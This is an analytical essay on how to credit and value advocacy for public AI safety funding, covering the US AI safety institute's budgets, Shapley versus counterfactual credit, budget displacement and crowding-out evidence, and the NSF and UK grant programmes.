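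The politicians claimed credit too. Senator Todd Young's *Young, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) welcomed the money in a joint statement from the four senators. The Senate Commerce Committee, which Cantwell chaired, published the same statement as *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. Schumer said he had "fought for this funding" in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding*. None of these statements credited an outside group, but that is only weak evidence against the Action Fund, because politicians rarely thank lobbyists in a press release. The decision belonged first to Shaheen, Moran and their House counterparts, then to both chambers and the president.

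The Action Fund's other letter, signed by more than 80 organisations, can't have helped win the $10 million, because it came more than six weeks after Biden signed the bill. The Federation of American Scientists (2024), one of the letter's five lead organisations, dates it 23 April. The signatories welcomed the $10 million as already enacted and asked for another $47.7 million for NIST's AI work in fiscal 2025. They included OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, the American Civil Liberties Union and Green-Lowe's Center for AI Policy.

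### What happened to the budget line

The larger coalition had less success. The White House asked for $50 million for the institute in fiscal 2025, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Statement on President's FY25 Budget Request* (2024). FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the institute received $10 million that year, as it had in fiscal 2024 and would again in 2026. Congress never agreed on ordinary spending bills for 2025. It passed a full-year continuing resolution, which mostly repeats the previous year's amounts, so the flat figure for 2025 doesn't show that the letter was a bad one.

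Advocates also asked Congress to authorise the American AI Safety Institute. The Center for AI Policy complained in *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* (2024) that the institute had announced less funding than its counterparts in Britain, the European Union, Canada and Singapore, and that the Commerce Department could abolish it without consulting Congress. Americans for Responsible Innovation and a technology trade body, the Information Technology Industry Council, organised another joint letter supporting authorisation. Committees in both chambers had approved bills to authorise the institute, but neither became law.

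In fiscal 2026, CAISI's $10 million was part of $55 million for NIST's AI work, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The same group had led a coalition asking again for the $47.7 million increase, as its letter for that year shows. The statement accompanying the bill, quoted by the budget-tracking service Federal Budget IQ, gives "no less than" $55 million for the wider AI work but only "up to" $10 million for CAISI, so NIST could have obeyed Congress and spent less than $10 million on CAISI. It seems to have spent slightly more, since *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives $11.0 million as the level from which the next budget would grow.

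The next budget, for fiscal 2027, is the first with a good chance of a real increase. The White House asked for $28.0 million for CAISI. In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved H.R. 9363, a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would not itself provide the money. Obernolte called that amount insufficient and proposed $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. The next month he told the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, that the right amount would be "closer to $100 million a year", as FedScoop reported, and Kratsios agreed that CAISI could use more resources.

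The House Appropriations Committee approved its spending bill in the spring on a party-line vote, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*. The Senate Appropriations Committee released its own text on 12 November. Its summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* (2026), gives $1.1 billion for NIST but no separate figure for CAISI. In mid-November the Senate committee's chair hadn't announced whether the committee would meet to debate its bills, and a stopgap law was funding the government until 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026).

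| Fiscal year | A request on record | What CAISI got |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $10 million, from ten members of Congress | up to $10 million |
| 2025 | $50 million, from the White House | $10 million |
| 2026 | $47.7 million more for all of NIST's AI work, from a coalition | up to $10 million |
| 2027 | $28 million, from the White House | undecided in mid-November 2026 |

Fiscal 2024 was the only year Congress gave exactly what the letter-writers asked for. That fits the Action Fund's account, but it would also fit if the writers had already learned what the appropriators were willing to give. Funding has stayed flat since then, which suggests that letters alone don't change the amount much. A letter could still have mattered more in the first year, when the negotiators had no previous amount to repeat.

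### Two ways to divide the credit

The usual measure of a person's contribution is counterfactual credit, which is the value of what happened minus the value of what would have happened without them. The change in probability in the multiplier formula applies the same idea to uncertain outcomes.

Counterfactual credit works well for one contributor but can look strange for several. Suppose three groups ask for $10 million, and Congress will grant it if at least two of them ask. If one group had not asked, the other two would still have won the money, so each group's counterfactual credit is zero, even though there would be no money without the groups. Now suppose Congress will grant the money only if all three ask. If any one group had not asked, there would be no money, so each can correctly claim credit for the full $10 million, and together they claim $30 million.

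The Shapley value, devised by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, always divides exactly the amount there is. Imagine that the contributors arrive one at a time in a random order, and that each gets credit for however much the total rises on arrival. The Shapley value is a contributor's average credit over every possible order:

Shapley value of i = (1 / n!) × the sum, over all n! orders, of [v(those before i, together with i) − v(those before i)]

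Here n is the number of contributors and v is the amount a given set of them would win. Three groups can arrive in six orders. The second group to arrive wins the money if any two are enough, and the third does if Congress insists on all three. Either way, each group is in the winning position in two of the six orders, so each gets credit for a third of the $10 million, or $3.33 million.

Some contributors may matter more than others. Suppose the $10 million requires the support of a committee chair and a request from at least one of two groups. In four of the six possible orders of arrival, the chair arrives after at least one group and secures the money. In the other two, the chair arrives first and the next group secures it. The chair therefore gets credit for $6.67 million and each group for $1.67 million.

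The table compares the two measures, in millions of dollars. Its last column gives a contributor's expected effect if each of the others has an 80 per cent chance of acting, independently of the rest.

| Invented game | Contributor | Counterfactual credit | Shapley value | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any two of three suffice | Each group | 0 | 3.33 | 3.2 |
| All three must ask | Each group | 10 | 3.33 | 6.4 |
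| A chair and either of two groups | The chair | 10 | 6.67 | 9.6 |
| A chair and either of two groups | Each group | 0 | 1.67 | 1.6 |

### The argument over Shapley values

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argued that counterfactual credit leads to paradoxes when several people share a result and that the Shapley value is a better measure. The EA Forum's reference page, also titled *Shapley values*, lists the measure's advantages: the shares add up to the total, people who contribute the same amount get the same credit, and the order in which they decided to cooperate doesn't matter. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* makes a similar case and warns that groups that overcount their contribution may make worse decisions.

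This can happen even if every group reports honestly. Suppose Congress will act only if all three groups ask, and each spends $4 million on its campaign. Each can say that it spent $4 million and that $10 million would have been lost without it, a multiplier of 2.5. But together they have spent $12 million to win $10 million. If a public dollar is worth the same to them as one of their own, they would have done better not to start. The Shapley value avoids this mistake by crediting each group with a third of the $10 million, or $3.33 million. Dividing that by $4 million gives a multiplier of 0.83, the same as for the three campaigns together.

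But suppose two of the groups have already spent their money and can't get it back. A donor is deciding whether to pay for the third campaign. If the donor gives $4 million, Congress will provide $10 million, and otherwise it will provide nothing. The donor should clearly pay. A donor who relied on the Shapley multiplier of 0.83 would refuse, and the first two groups' $8 million would be wasted.

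A donor choosing the next grant therefore needs to know its marginal effect, which is what will change because of this grant, given what everybody else has done or is likely to do. The Shapley value is instead a way to share out credit for a result that several people produced. It may be a fair way to divide a prize or compare the records of groups that worked together. Donors deciding whether to start the three campaigns don't need it either, because they can treat the campaigns as a single purchase and see that they would spend $12 million to get $10 million.

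A group's Shapley share and its expected marginal effect are closely related. Assume that each of the other contributors will act with the same probability, p. If any two of three groups suffice, one group makes the difference when exactly one of the others acts, which has a probability of 2p(1 − p). Averaged over all values of p from 0 to 1, this is one third, the group's Shapley share. If Congress insists on all three, the probability is p², which also averages one third. In general, the Shapley value is the marginal effect that someone would estimate if they had no idea how likely the others were to act. Most donors have some idea. If p is 80 per cent, the group's expected effect is close to its Shapley value when any two groups suffice, but nearly twice as large when Congress insists on all three.

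Shapley values also depend on who counts as a contributor. In the game with the committee chair, each group gets $1.67 million. If the chair's support is already certain, an analyst might treat it as background and divide the credit between the two groups alone, which gives them $5 million each. If there are 80 interchangeable groups instead of two, the chair gets $9.88 million and each group about $1,500. Counting a coalition as one contributor instead of 80 can also change the result, and the Shapley formula doesn't determine which count is right.

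Suppose the actual $10 million required both the Commerce Department and the appropriators, and that any one of the Senate letter, the House letter and Schumer's support would have been enough to persuade the appropriators. The department and the appropriators would then each get credit for $4.5 million, and the two letters and Schumer's support would get about $333,000 each. At the invented cost of $20,000, the Action Fund's multiplier would fall from 500 to 17, and the fund would still have to share that credit with the members of Congress who signed its letter.

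Those assumptions favor the letter by treating Schumer and the senators as independent, although three of the four worked closely with him on AI. They also count against it by assuming that each request was certain to succeed, so an extra one could add nothing. In practice, a second or third request may reassure an undecided appropriator. The best evidence for the Action Fund's claim would be testimony from the senators' offices or the subcommittee's staff about what they had planned to do before anyone approached them.

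### When impact reports claim more than the budget

If the Action Fund, Young, Cantwell and Schumer each took credit for all of the fiscal 2024 money, their claims would add up to $40 million, four times what Congress appropriated. The politicians' claims do little harm, since donors are unlikely to use a senator's press release to compare grants. The danger is greater when several charities report the same win to the same donor.

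This could soon happen with CAISI's budget for fiscal 2027. In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other signatories, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, asked House appropriators to increase funding for NIST and CAISI. OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the 2024 letter, didn't sign this one. If Congress gives CAISI the $17 million increase that the White House requested, and all 26 signatories each claim the full amount, their claims will total $442 million. The signatories' donors, and any foundation that pays for a congressional fellow, could then count the same money again.

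Advocates can also give a misleading impression without claiming that they caused anything. *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*, MacKenzie's release for Americans for Responsible Innovation on the fiscal 2026 bill, mentions the group's coalition letter just before reporting that NIST's budget would rise from $1.16 billion to $1.85 billion. A reader could easily conclude that the letter helped win the extra $690 million. But according to Gates and Szakal's breakdown, $663 million of the increase was for projects that members of Congress had requested for particular recipients, and funding for NIST's own laboratory programmes fell by $13 million.

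A funder of AI safety advocacy could avoid double counting as NCRP did, by pooling its grantees' wins and costs. Suppose a foundation gives $100,000 to each of five signatories for work on CAISI's budget, and Congress approves the $17 million increase. Each grantee could report a multiplier of 170, but the foundation has spent $500,000, so its naive multiplier is 34. Reporting 34 would still give the foundation all the credit for an increase that the White House had requested and 21 other signatories had supported.

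## What the new money replaces

If Congress gives CAISI the $17 million increase that the White House requested for fiscal 2027, work on AI safety may grow by much less than $17 million. The money may come from another programme, NIST may relabel work it already funded, donors or companies may cut their own spending, or CAISI may hire people already doing similar work elsewhere. These effects enter the multiplier formula in different places, so it helps to consider them separately.

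### Other lines under the same topline

CAISI shares a fixed total with the other programmes in its appropriations bill. If an advocate wins CAISI an extra $5 million and the total stays the same, spending on AI testing still rises by the full $5 million, so the additional share (a) is 1. The displaced value (d) accounts for what the other programmes lose.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* puts the bill at $81.06 billion, in line with its allocation. Some of that spending is hard to refuse. The Census Bureau has to prepare for the 2030 count, and the committee would give it $1.9 billion, up from the $1.5 billion for fiscal 2026 reported in FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*. That increase is more than twenty times what the White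 House wants to add to CAISI. Negotiators trade hundreds of items against each other, so an outsider can rarely tell where the money for a small increase came from.

### Old work under a new name

Relabelling existing work as new reduces the share of the money that is additional. An agency told to spend $10 million on a new AI safety centre can fully comply by staffing it with testers it already employs in other laboratories, and use the money this frees for something else.

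Relabelling is hard to measure because the people doing it keep the accounts. Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and colleagues detected it among Chinese companies in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (2021). The companies paid a lower tax rate if their research spending passed a set share of sales. Many reported spending just above the threshold, and their administrative expenses dropped at the same point, which suggests that they had reclassified ordinary costs as research. The economists estimated that relabelling accounted for 24.2 per cent of reported research spending. NIST has a weaker incentive to relabel because it gets no tax cut for doing AI safety work. But a laboratory director who wants to keep existing staff has a good reason to describe their work as whatever Congress is funding.

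The more general problem is fungibility, the ease with which a budget holder can move other money away from a purpose when new money is earmarked for it. Economists have mostly studied it in grants from central to local government. In theory, a grant for schools should have nearly the same effect as raising local residents' incomes by the same amount, because the town can cut its own school taxes. Residents typically want only 5 to 10 cents of each extra dollar of income spent on local public services, so most of the grant should end up as tax cuts.

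Hines and Thaler (1995), in *The Flypaper Effect*, collected studies that instead found local spending rose by between 25 cents and one dollar for each dollar of grant money. The name refers to the money's tendency to stick where it lands.

These early estimates may be too high, because governments often send grants to places that already intended to spend more. Two later studies accounted for this and found that less of the grant money became extra spending. In *Endogenous Federal Grants and Crowd-out of State Government Spending*, Knight (2002) used the political power of each state's members of Congress to isolate increases in American highway grants that were unrelated to the state's own plans. States cut their own highway spending by nearly as much as they received. In *Do Federal Grants Boost School Spending?*, Gordon (2004) studied federal aid for schools with poor pupils, which changed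 abruptly when new census figures came out. Spending at first rose by about a dollar for each extra dollar of aid, but within about three years local governments had cut their own contributions enough to cancel most of the increase.

Gordon's result suggests that a year after an AI safety campaign wins funding may be too early to evaluate it. The new budget line may look wholly additional at that point but much less so later, once the agency has had time to adjust its other plans.

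NIST has no local taxes to cut, and Congress restricts how NIST can move money between programmes. According to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B 'Minibus' Funding Deal*, the fiscal 2026 law requires congressional approval before agencies shift funds in ways that create or eliminate programmes, or that cut a programme's staff or funding by more than 5 per cent. This makes large diversions difficult but leaves room for small ones. NIST's core measurement work received $332.0 million in fiscal 2026, and 5 per cent of that, $16.6 million, is more than CAISI's entire budget line.

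### Donors and companies that spend less

Public money can also lead private funders to withdraw. Andreoni and Payne measured this in *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?* (2011), using records from more than 8,000 American charities over several years. Crowding out was about 75 per cent, almost all of it because charities put less effort into raising money once they had a government grant. A $10,000 grant reduced a charity's fundraising costs by $1,370 and its donations by $7,271. The charity had about $4,100 more to spend on its programmes, counting the saving on fundraising.

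Results from other studies vary widely. De Wit and Bekkers (2017) combined earlier research in a meta-analysis, *Government Support and Charitable Donations*. On average, an extra dollar from the government reduced private giving by 64 cents in laboratory experiments but increased it by 6 cents in studies of real donations. Part of the gap may be because people in an experiment know exactly what the government has given, while most real donors don't.

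CAISI doesn't raise money from the public, so the mechanism Andreoni and Payne found can't operate there. It could operate at a non-profit that wins a government contract to test AI models. A bigger risk for AI safety comes from the few large foundations that supply much of the private money and follow policy closely. If CAISI begins to test models for dangerous biological knowledge, a foundation may decide it no longer needs to pay a private group to do so.

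The effect of crowding out depends on how foundations spend the money they withdraw. Suppose a hypothetical $10 million budget line is worth 0.4 philanthropic safety dollars per public dollar, and the government's other use of the money would have been worth 0.05. Before any crowding out, the net gain is $3.5 million in philanthropic safety dollars. If foundations then withdraw $3 million from similar work, the gain stays at $3.5 million if they spend it on equally good AI safety projects, but falls to $0.5 million if they spend it on something with no value for AI safety.

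The simple formula would treat this as an additional share of 0.7 and give a gain of $2.45 million. That figure is wrong in both cases, because the formula assumes replaced money returns to the government's other programmes. The formula works for relabelling inside an agency, but for crowded-out donations it is better to leave *a* unchanged and subtract the lost donations separately, after allowing for what donors do with the money they save.

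Public research money seems to attract companies' research spending more often than it replaces it. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen examined this in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, using changes in defence research budgets, which mostly follow military events rather than the prospects of particular industries. When government-funded research in an industry rose by 10 per cent, companies increased their own research spending by 5 to 6 per cent. But those companies could hope to sell what they discovered. A developer gains less from testing its own model for dangerous abilities, so it might run fewer tests if CAISI tests the model for free. Developers might also test more thoroughly beforehand to avoid an embarrassing result. No study has yet settled which response is more common.

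### A limited pool of researchers

Even when new money adds fully to research spending, the amount of research may grow by less, because some of the money goes to higher pay. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) pointed out that most research spending goes on salaries and that scientists take years to train, so a government that suddenly wants more research bids for people who already have jobs. He used data on American scientists and engineers from 1968 to 1994 and found that their pay rose significantly when federal research spending did. He concluded that ignoring this effect could make research policy look 30 to 50 per cent more effective than it was. Companies without federal contracts also had to pay their scientists more, so some of them could afford less research.

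The size of the effect depends on the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which the number of researchers grows when pay rises by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is e, and all the money goes on pay, then for small increases:

Share of extra spending that buys more research = e / (1 + e)

With a supply elasticity of 0.5, only a third of the extra money buys additional research, and the rest raises the pay of people already doing it. The share that buys additional research rises to a half with an elasticity of 1 and three-quarters with an elasticity of 3. Supply becomes more elastic over time as students choose the better-paid field, so a steady increase announced in advance should buy more research than a sudden one of the same size.

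AI researchers have many other offers. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) reported in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, compared with 21 per cent in 2004. CAISI can't do much to raise researchers' pay, because its proposed budget increase is about a thousandth of what OpenAI alone spent on research and development in 2025, and its salaries follow a government scale. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists 34 new posts for CAISI, with salaries of $143,913 or $169,279 a year for AI research scientists, far below what a leading AI company would offer many of them. The more likely problem is that CAISI can't fill the posts, or fills them with people already working on AI safety.

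The second possibility could matter because the field is small. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted roughly 600 people working full-time on technical AI safety. NIST expects its 34 posts to provide about 25 full-time workers in the first year, or around 4 per cent of that total. If 10 of the 25 came from equivalent safety jobs and their old employers couldn't replace them, CAISI would have added 15 people to the field. Others might come from cybersecurity or companies building more capable models, and some advocates would count those moves as a double gain.

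Pay is also a smaller share of CAISI's proposed increase than of the research spending Goolsbee studied. Salaries and benefits account for about $5.1 million of the $16.1 million that NIST itemises. Much of the rest is for research contracts, equipment, communications and outside services, although contractors have to hire researchers too.

### NIST's accounts

NIST's budget is the best place to check whether the CAISI budget line displaces other spending. The table gives the main figures. Laboratory funding excludes projects that members of Congress requested for outside institutions, except in fiscal 2023, where the figure is the total for the whole research account.

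| Fiscal year | Laboratory funding | AI research | CAISI | Wording of the CAISI line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | below $953 million | no separate line | did not exist | none |
| 2024 | $857.2 million | no separate line | $10 million | "up to" |
| 2025 | $857.2 million | $51.0 million | $10 million | full-year continuing resolution |
| 2026 | $843.9 million | $56.0 million | $10 million (NIST's base: $11 million) | "up to" |
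| 2027, White House request | $729.2 million | $73.0 million | $27 million or $28 million | a request, not an instruction |
| 2027, House committee | $725.4 million | no minimum | $15 million | "up to" |

The two figures for CAISI in the 2027 request, $27 million and $28 million, probably describe the same plan. NIST adds $0.9 million to its AI line for inflation, then requests another $16.1 million, which would take CAISI from $11 million to $27 million. Gates and Szakal get $28 million because they count the AI line's whole $17 million rise, from $56.0 million to $73.0 million.

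In fiscal 2026 NIST's AI research had a floor ("no less than") but CAISI had only a ceiling ("up to"), so NIST could have left CAISI small and spent the money on other AI research. Both phrases come from an explanatory statement, not the act itself. According to the Congressional Record (2026), that statement has the same effect on the allocation of funds as the one that normally accompanies a House and Senate agreement. Because advocates care about a particular team, a floor for CAISI would be worth more to them than a larger ceiling. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signatories blurred the difference when their April 2026 letter described the line as "$10 million allocated" to CAISI.

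The published accounts don't show what the first CAISI budget line replaced. In fiscal 2024 Congress let NIST spend $10 million on the new institute, about 1.2 per cent of its laboratory funding. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) lists AI as one of eight priorities within a laboratory programme that received $743.5 million that year, but gives no separate amount for AI. The published totals would look the same whether NIST paid for the institute by trimming dozens of projects slightly, transferring AI staff or leaving other posts vacant.

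In fiscal 2026, laboratory funding fell by about $13 million, but the AI line rose by $5 million (10 per cent). Funding for core measurement science, which maintains the national standards for units such as the kilogram, fell from $388.8 million to $332.0 million. Quantum research gained $28 million (45 per cent) and biotechnology $16.3 million (40 per cent), so AI accounted for only about a tenth of the growth in what NIST calls critical and emerging technologies. If the new money did displace measurement science, most of it went to subjects that AI safety advocates hadn't campaigned for.

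Relabelling might explain some of this shift, since NIST reorganised its budget categories between the two submissions. The staffing figures are some evidence that NIST didn't simply move people between categories. Posts fell from 141 to 130 in quantum research and from 163 to 150 in biotechnology, although both budgets rose. If NIST had mainly moved measurement scientists into those categories, posts should have increased. AI posts rose from 81 to 93, while NIST's laboratories lost 225 posts overall. NIST may have filled the twelve additional AI posts with new hires or existing staff.

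More surprisingly, NIST had $51.0 million for AI research in fiscal 2025 but committed only $38.2 million, about 75 per cent. For the laboratories as a whole, commitments equalled 98 per cent of the year's funding. Vacancies don't fully explain the difference, because the AI programme had filled about the same share of its posts as the laboratories had. NIST planned to catch up in fiscal 2026 by committing $70.0 million against $56.0 million of new funding. If an advocate had won another $5 million for AI research in 2025, it might therefore have funded no additional work that year and some the next.

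### The fiscal 2027 proposals

The White House request would make CAISI larger without taking money from NIST's other AI work, which would stay at about $45 million before inflation. NIST proposes cutting $145.1 million from nine research programmes outside AI, including $52.9 million from core measurement, $29.5 million from quantum research and $20.4 million from biotechnology.

CAISI's increase could have caused only about a ninth of these cuts. A year earlier, the White House had already proposed cutting NIST's laboratory programmes by 17 per cent, without asking for any increases. The areas it wanted to reduce or eliminate included environmental measurement, firearm forensics and health technology standards. Congress mostly rejected those cuts. The cuts in the 2027 request are therefore a poor forecast of what CAISI's growth would displace, although they show which programmes the administration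 values least.

Under the House version, the new money is much more likely to displace other AI work. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) would give CAISI up to $15 million but tells NIST to use part of it for a grant programme on the security and location of AI chips. If those grants cost $4 million, CAISI would have $11 million for everything else, the same as now. The committee also tells NIST to write a framework for securing AI systems and guidance on open-source models, each within 180 days and without dedicated funding. Since the committee sets no minimum for NIST's AI research as a whole, NIST could pay for a larger CAISI by shrinking its other AI teams.

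The House committee also protects some competing work. It tells NIST to keep quantum research at no less than its fiscal 2026 level, which was $28 million above the White House request. With slightly less laboratory funding in total, NIST would have to cut more from the programmes the committee didn't protect.

### Estimating the additional share

An analyst who doesn't know what a new budget line replaced can start by comparing it with the larger budget that contains it. For CAISI, that would naturally be NIST's total AI research budget. If both grow by $4 million, there is no sign that existing AI work was relabelled. If only CAISI's budget grows, almost none of the increase may be new money. This test misses AI work that NIST previously classed as cybersecurity or general computing, so the analyst can also ask former staff how many of the centre's people came from elsewhere in the agency.

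The analyst also has to estimate how the total would have changed without the new line. Suppose NIST would have raised spending on other AI research by $3 million on its own, but cancels that plan when Congress gives CAISI $4 million more. The accounts show AI funding growing by $4 million, but only $1 million of that is additional, so a is 0.25. Comparing AI with similar fields at NIST can help a little, but the comparison is weak for 2026 because quantum research and biotechnology also had supporters in Congress.

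Earlier campaigns give a rough range for how much of the money is new. About 45 per cent of the first National Nanotechnology Initiative budget was new, as was about 40 per cent of NIH's AIDS spending in 1983 and most of the money for the Army's breast cancer programme. The flypaper studies found that anywhere from almost none to all of the money stuck. For a small line with "up to" wording in a shrinking laboratory budget, a range of 0.3 to 0.9 seems reasonable, and a precise estimate would be hard to defend without inside information.

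### Estimating the displaced value

To estimate the displaced value, an analyst can list the programmes that might otherwise have had the money, guess how likely each was to lose it, and average their values, weighted by those likelihoods. If an increase for CAISI came from the nine programmes that NIST's 2027 request would cut, in proportion to the proposed cuts, biotechnology would supply 14 per cent of the money and cybersecurity 3 per cent. If, for illustration, a dollar of cybersecurity research is worth 0.2 philanthropic safety dollars, a dollar of biotechnology 0.1 and a dollar of anything else 0.02, the displaced value is about 0.04 philanthropic safety dollars for each dollar of the increase.

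The average can hide exceptions. For example, the same House report contains up to $6 million for standards on screening orders of synthetic DNA, which help stop people from making dangerous viruses. A donor who worries about AI partly because it could help terrorists build biological weapons might value that work more than another model test. In the cautious case used earlier to illustrate the multiplier, a dollar of the safety line was worth 0.2. If the increase were taken entirely from work also worth 0.2 per dollar, the campaign would achieve nothing, even if it won all the money it asked for.

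The choice of unit also matters, because firearm forensics has almost no value when measured in philanthropic safety dollars, even though it can help prevent wrongful convictions. GiveWell avoided this problem by valuing government spending on different purposes in a common unit of welfare. An AI safety donor who cares about people's welfare in general should do the same and count the benefits of ordinary measurement science, health research and disaster prevention. That raises d, but probably not enough to change the answer for someone who thinks AI could kill billions of people.

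### When displacement is a gain

The proposal to reserve 2 per cent of a research budget for safety would add no money to the total. It would displace other research, so it is worthwhile only if the safety projects that researchers start are better than the projects they give up.

Relabelling can also help if it changes what people do. Suppose NIST moves ten computer scientists from measuring the accuracy of face recognition to testing whether AI models can help hackers. Spending hasn't risen, but ten more people are working on the risk that advocates care about. If the scientists keep doing the same work under a new team name, nothing is gained. The two cases look the same in a budget table, but you can often tell them apart by comparing the team's publications before and after the move.

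Displacement may be most useful when public money replaces donors' money. A foundation that no longer has to pay for routine model tests can fund work that a government body can't easily do, such as criticising the government's own use of AI. This requires a public programme that is good enough to replace the private one and likely to last. A foundation that closes a private testing group after CAISI has one good year may find it hard to rebuild the group if Congress cuts CAISI's funding.

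## Public AI safety research programmes and who set their agendas

After campaigners win public money for AI safety research, an agency still shapes what gets studied by writing a call for proposals and choosing among the applicants. Drexler's experience with nanotechnology shows that the result can be far from what a campaigner wanted. Several governments now run research programmes labelled AI safety. Their calls, awards and staff lists are mostly public, so outsiders can often tell who set the research questions.

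### An American programme from negotiation to awards

In February 2023, the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the computing research at American universities, opened Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme that supporters of AI safety had asked for. *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, announced the call "after a year of negotiation" and described Open Philanthropy's funding as essential. One commenter was delighted because $20 million was about as much as the world had spent on AI safety in 2020, which was estimated at $10 million to $50 million.

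NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered $10 million in each of two fiscal years, for about nine awards a year. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years. Larger ones could receive up to $1.5 million over four years but had to run experiments on a working system. A "learning-enabled system" is any system with a part that learns from data, so the term covers chatbots, self-driving cars and power grid controls.

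Parts of the call reflect the concerns of AI safety researchers. NSF warned of systems "competently achieving unintended objectives" and invited work on interpreting a model's internal logic. It also excluded projects that would make a system safer mainly by making it better at its ordinary task. According to the LessWrong post, this ruled out research that would greatly advance AI capabilities. A commenter replied that the exclusion was narrower, since a project could give AI developers useful new tools without raising any standard performance score. The commenter's reading fits the text better.

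Other parts came from engineering. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was already using the term "learning-enabled" in 2017, when it launched Assured Autonomy, a programme to make vehicles and machines with learning components dependable. The contacts for NSF's own call were four of its programme directors, from three computing divisions. Applicants had to define safety precisely, list the assumptions about the environment under which it would hold, and show how they would test or prove it. An engineer can define safe driving as keeping a certain distance from pedestrians in given weather and traffic. A chatbot's honesty is much harder to define this way, so these requirements probably favoured people who work on physical machines.

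The awards are consistent with that. NSF split the first $10.9 million among 11 projects, an average of just under $1 million each. The projects can be sorted roughly by subject from NSF's summaries.

| Subject | Projects | What they study |
|---|---|---|
| Robots, vehicles and other autonomous systems | 4 | A supervisor that watches a robot and intervenes (Princeton); stress tests for self-driving software (Virginia); adapting to unexpected obstacles (Illinois and South Carolina); safety assessment of autonomous systems (Nebraska and Augusta) |
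| Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error | 2 | Learning methods with safety guarantees (Michigan, Arizona State and Ohio State; Pennsylvania) |
| Power systems | 1 | Keeping electricity systems safe in rare events (Virginia Tech and Berkeley) |
| General methods | 2 | Detecting unfamiliar data (Wisconsin); managing risk in unknown environments (Pennsylvania and Berkeley) |
| Generative models | 2 | Theoretical assurances for systems like ChatGPT (Harvard); safety constraints on AI that generates sequences such as text (UCLA and Illinois) |

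Seven of the 11 concern robots, vehicles, power systems or reinforcement learning. Only the last two are about the kind of model that most worries the programme's supporters, and only Harvard's title mentions the long term.

Some people in the field think this is too strict and that most of the projects could be relevant to advanced AI. Developers use reinforcement learning to train language models, so guarantees for other reinforcement learners might carry over to them. A model that meets unfamiliar data can fail whether it is steering a car or writing code. Princeton's supervisor also partly resembles proposals to have a trusted system watch a more capable AI and block dangerous actions. But methods that work for a car with a few dozen measurable quantities often fail for a model with billions of parameters, and readers can't tell from a summary whether a research team intends to extend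 its methods that far. The number of relevant projects is therefore somewhere between two and nearly all of them.

Open Philanthropy's partnership with NSF is weak evidence for the generous view. Open Philanthropy influenced the call for proposals, but NSF ran the review and made the awards. Open Philanthropy's staff could watch the review and read the unattributed comments, but they had no vote. NSF also barred them and the staff of Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money, from taking part in any proposal.

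### What Open Philanthropy's $5 million bought

Open Philanthropy gave NSF $5 million to regrant through the programme. If that was part of the $20 million, as the LessWrong post implies, the public share was at most $15 million. If the first $10.9 million was split in the same proportions, about $8.2 million of it was public money.

The $15 million probably came from NSF's existing computing budget rather than from new money. NSF divides most of its large research appropriation among its programmes itself, and its call made the awards "subject to the availability of funds" without mentioning any money that Congress had set aside for them. If so, the $15 million would otherwise have funded other computing research. Some of the same people might still have received it, because robotics and control researchers could already apply to NSF's programme on cyber-physical systems (machines run by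 software).

Dividing $15 million by $5 million gives a naive multiplier of 3, before counting a year of negotiators' time. This is small compared with most lobbying claims because the supporters had to pay for a quarter of the programme. But their $5 million also funded research, so a fair comparison has to include that research's results.

This illustration assumes that the grant caused the whole programme, that a relevant NSF project does as much good per dollar as one Open Philanthropy would have chosen itself, and that an irrelevant project does none. It also assumes that each displaced NSF dollar would have done 5 per cent as much good as a philanthropic dollar spent on safety. Open Philanthropy then breaks even if about 29 per cent of the $20 million goes to relevant projects, or slightly more than three projects in 11. If only two in 11 are relevant, the grant achieved about 0.6 times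 as much as the same money could have achieved elsewhere. If four are relevant, it achieved about 1.3 times as much. The case for the partnership therefore depends on whether a couple of the robotics or reinforcement learning projects turn out to be useful for advanced AI.

NSF closed its second round of applications in January 2024 and has since archived the programme. The longest projects from that round could run until about 2028, but researchers can no longer apply, so an estimate based on five or ten years of funding would have been far too high.

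### The Alignment Project

UK AISI, best known for testing AI models, also gives grants. It launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million to fund research on making AI systems do what people intend and on keeping control of those that don't. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. More than 800 teams from 42 countries applied. UK AISI shortlisted 101, helped them improve their plans and budgets, and funded 60, so the average award was about £450,000.

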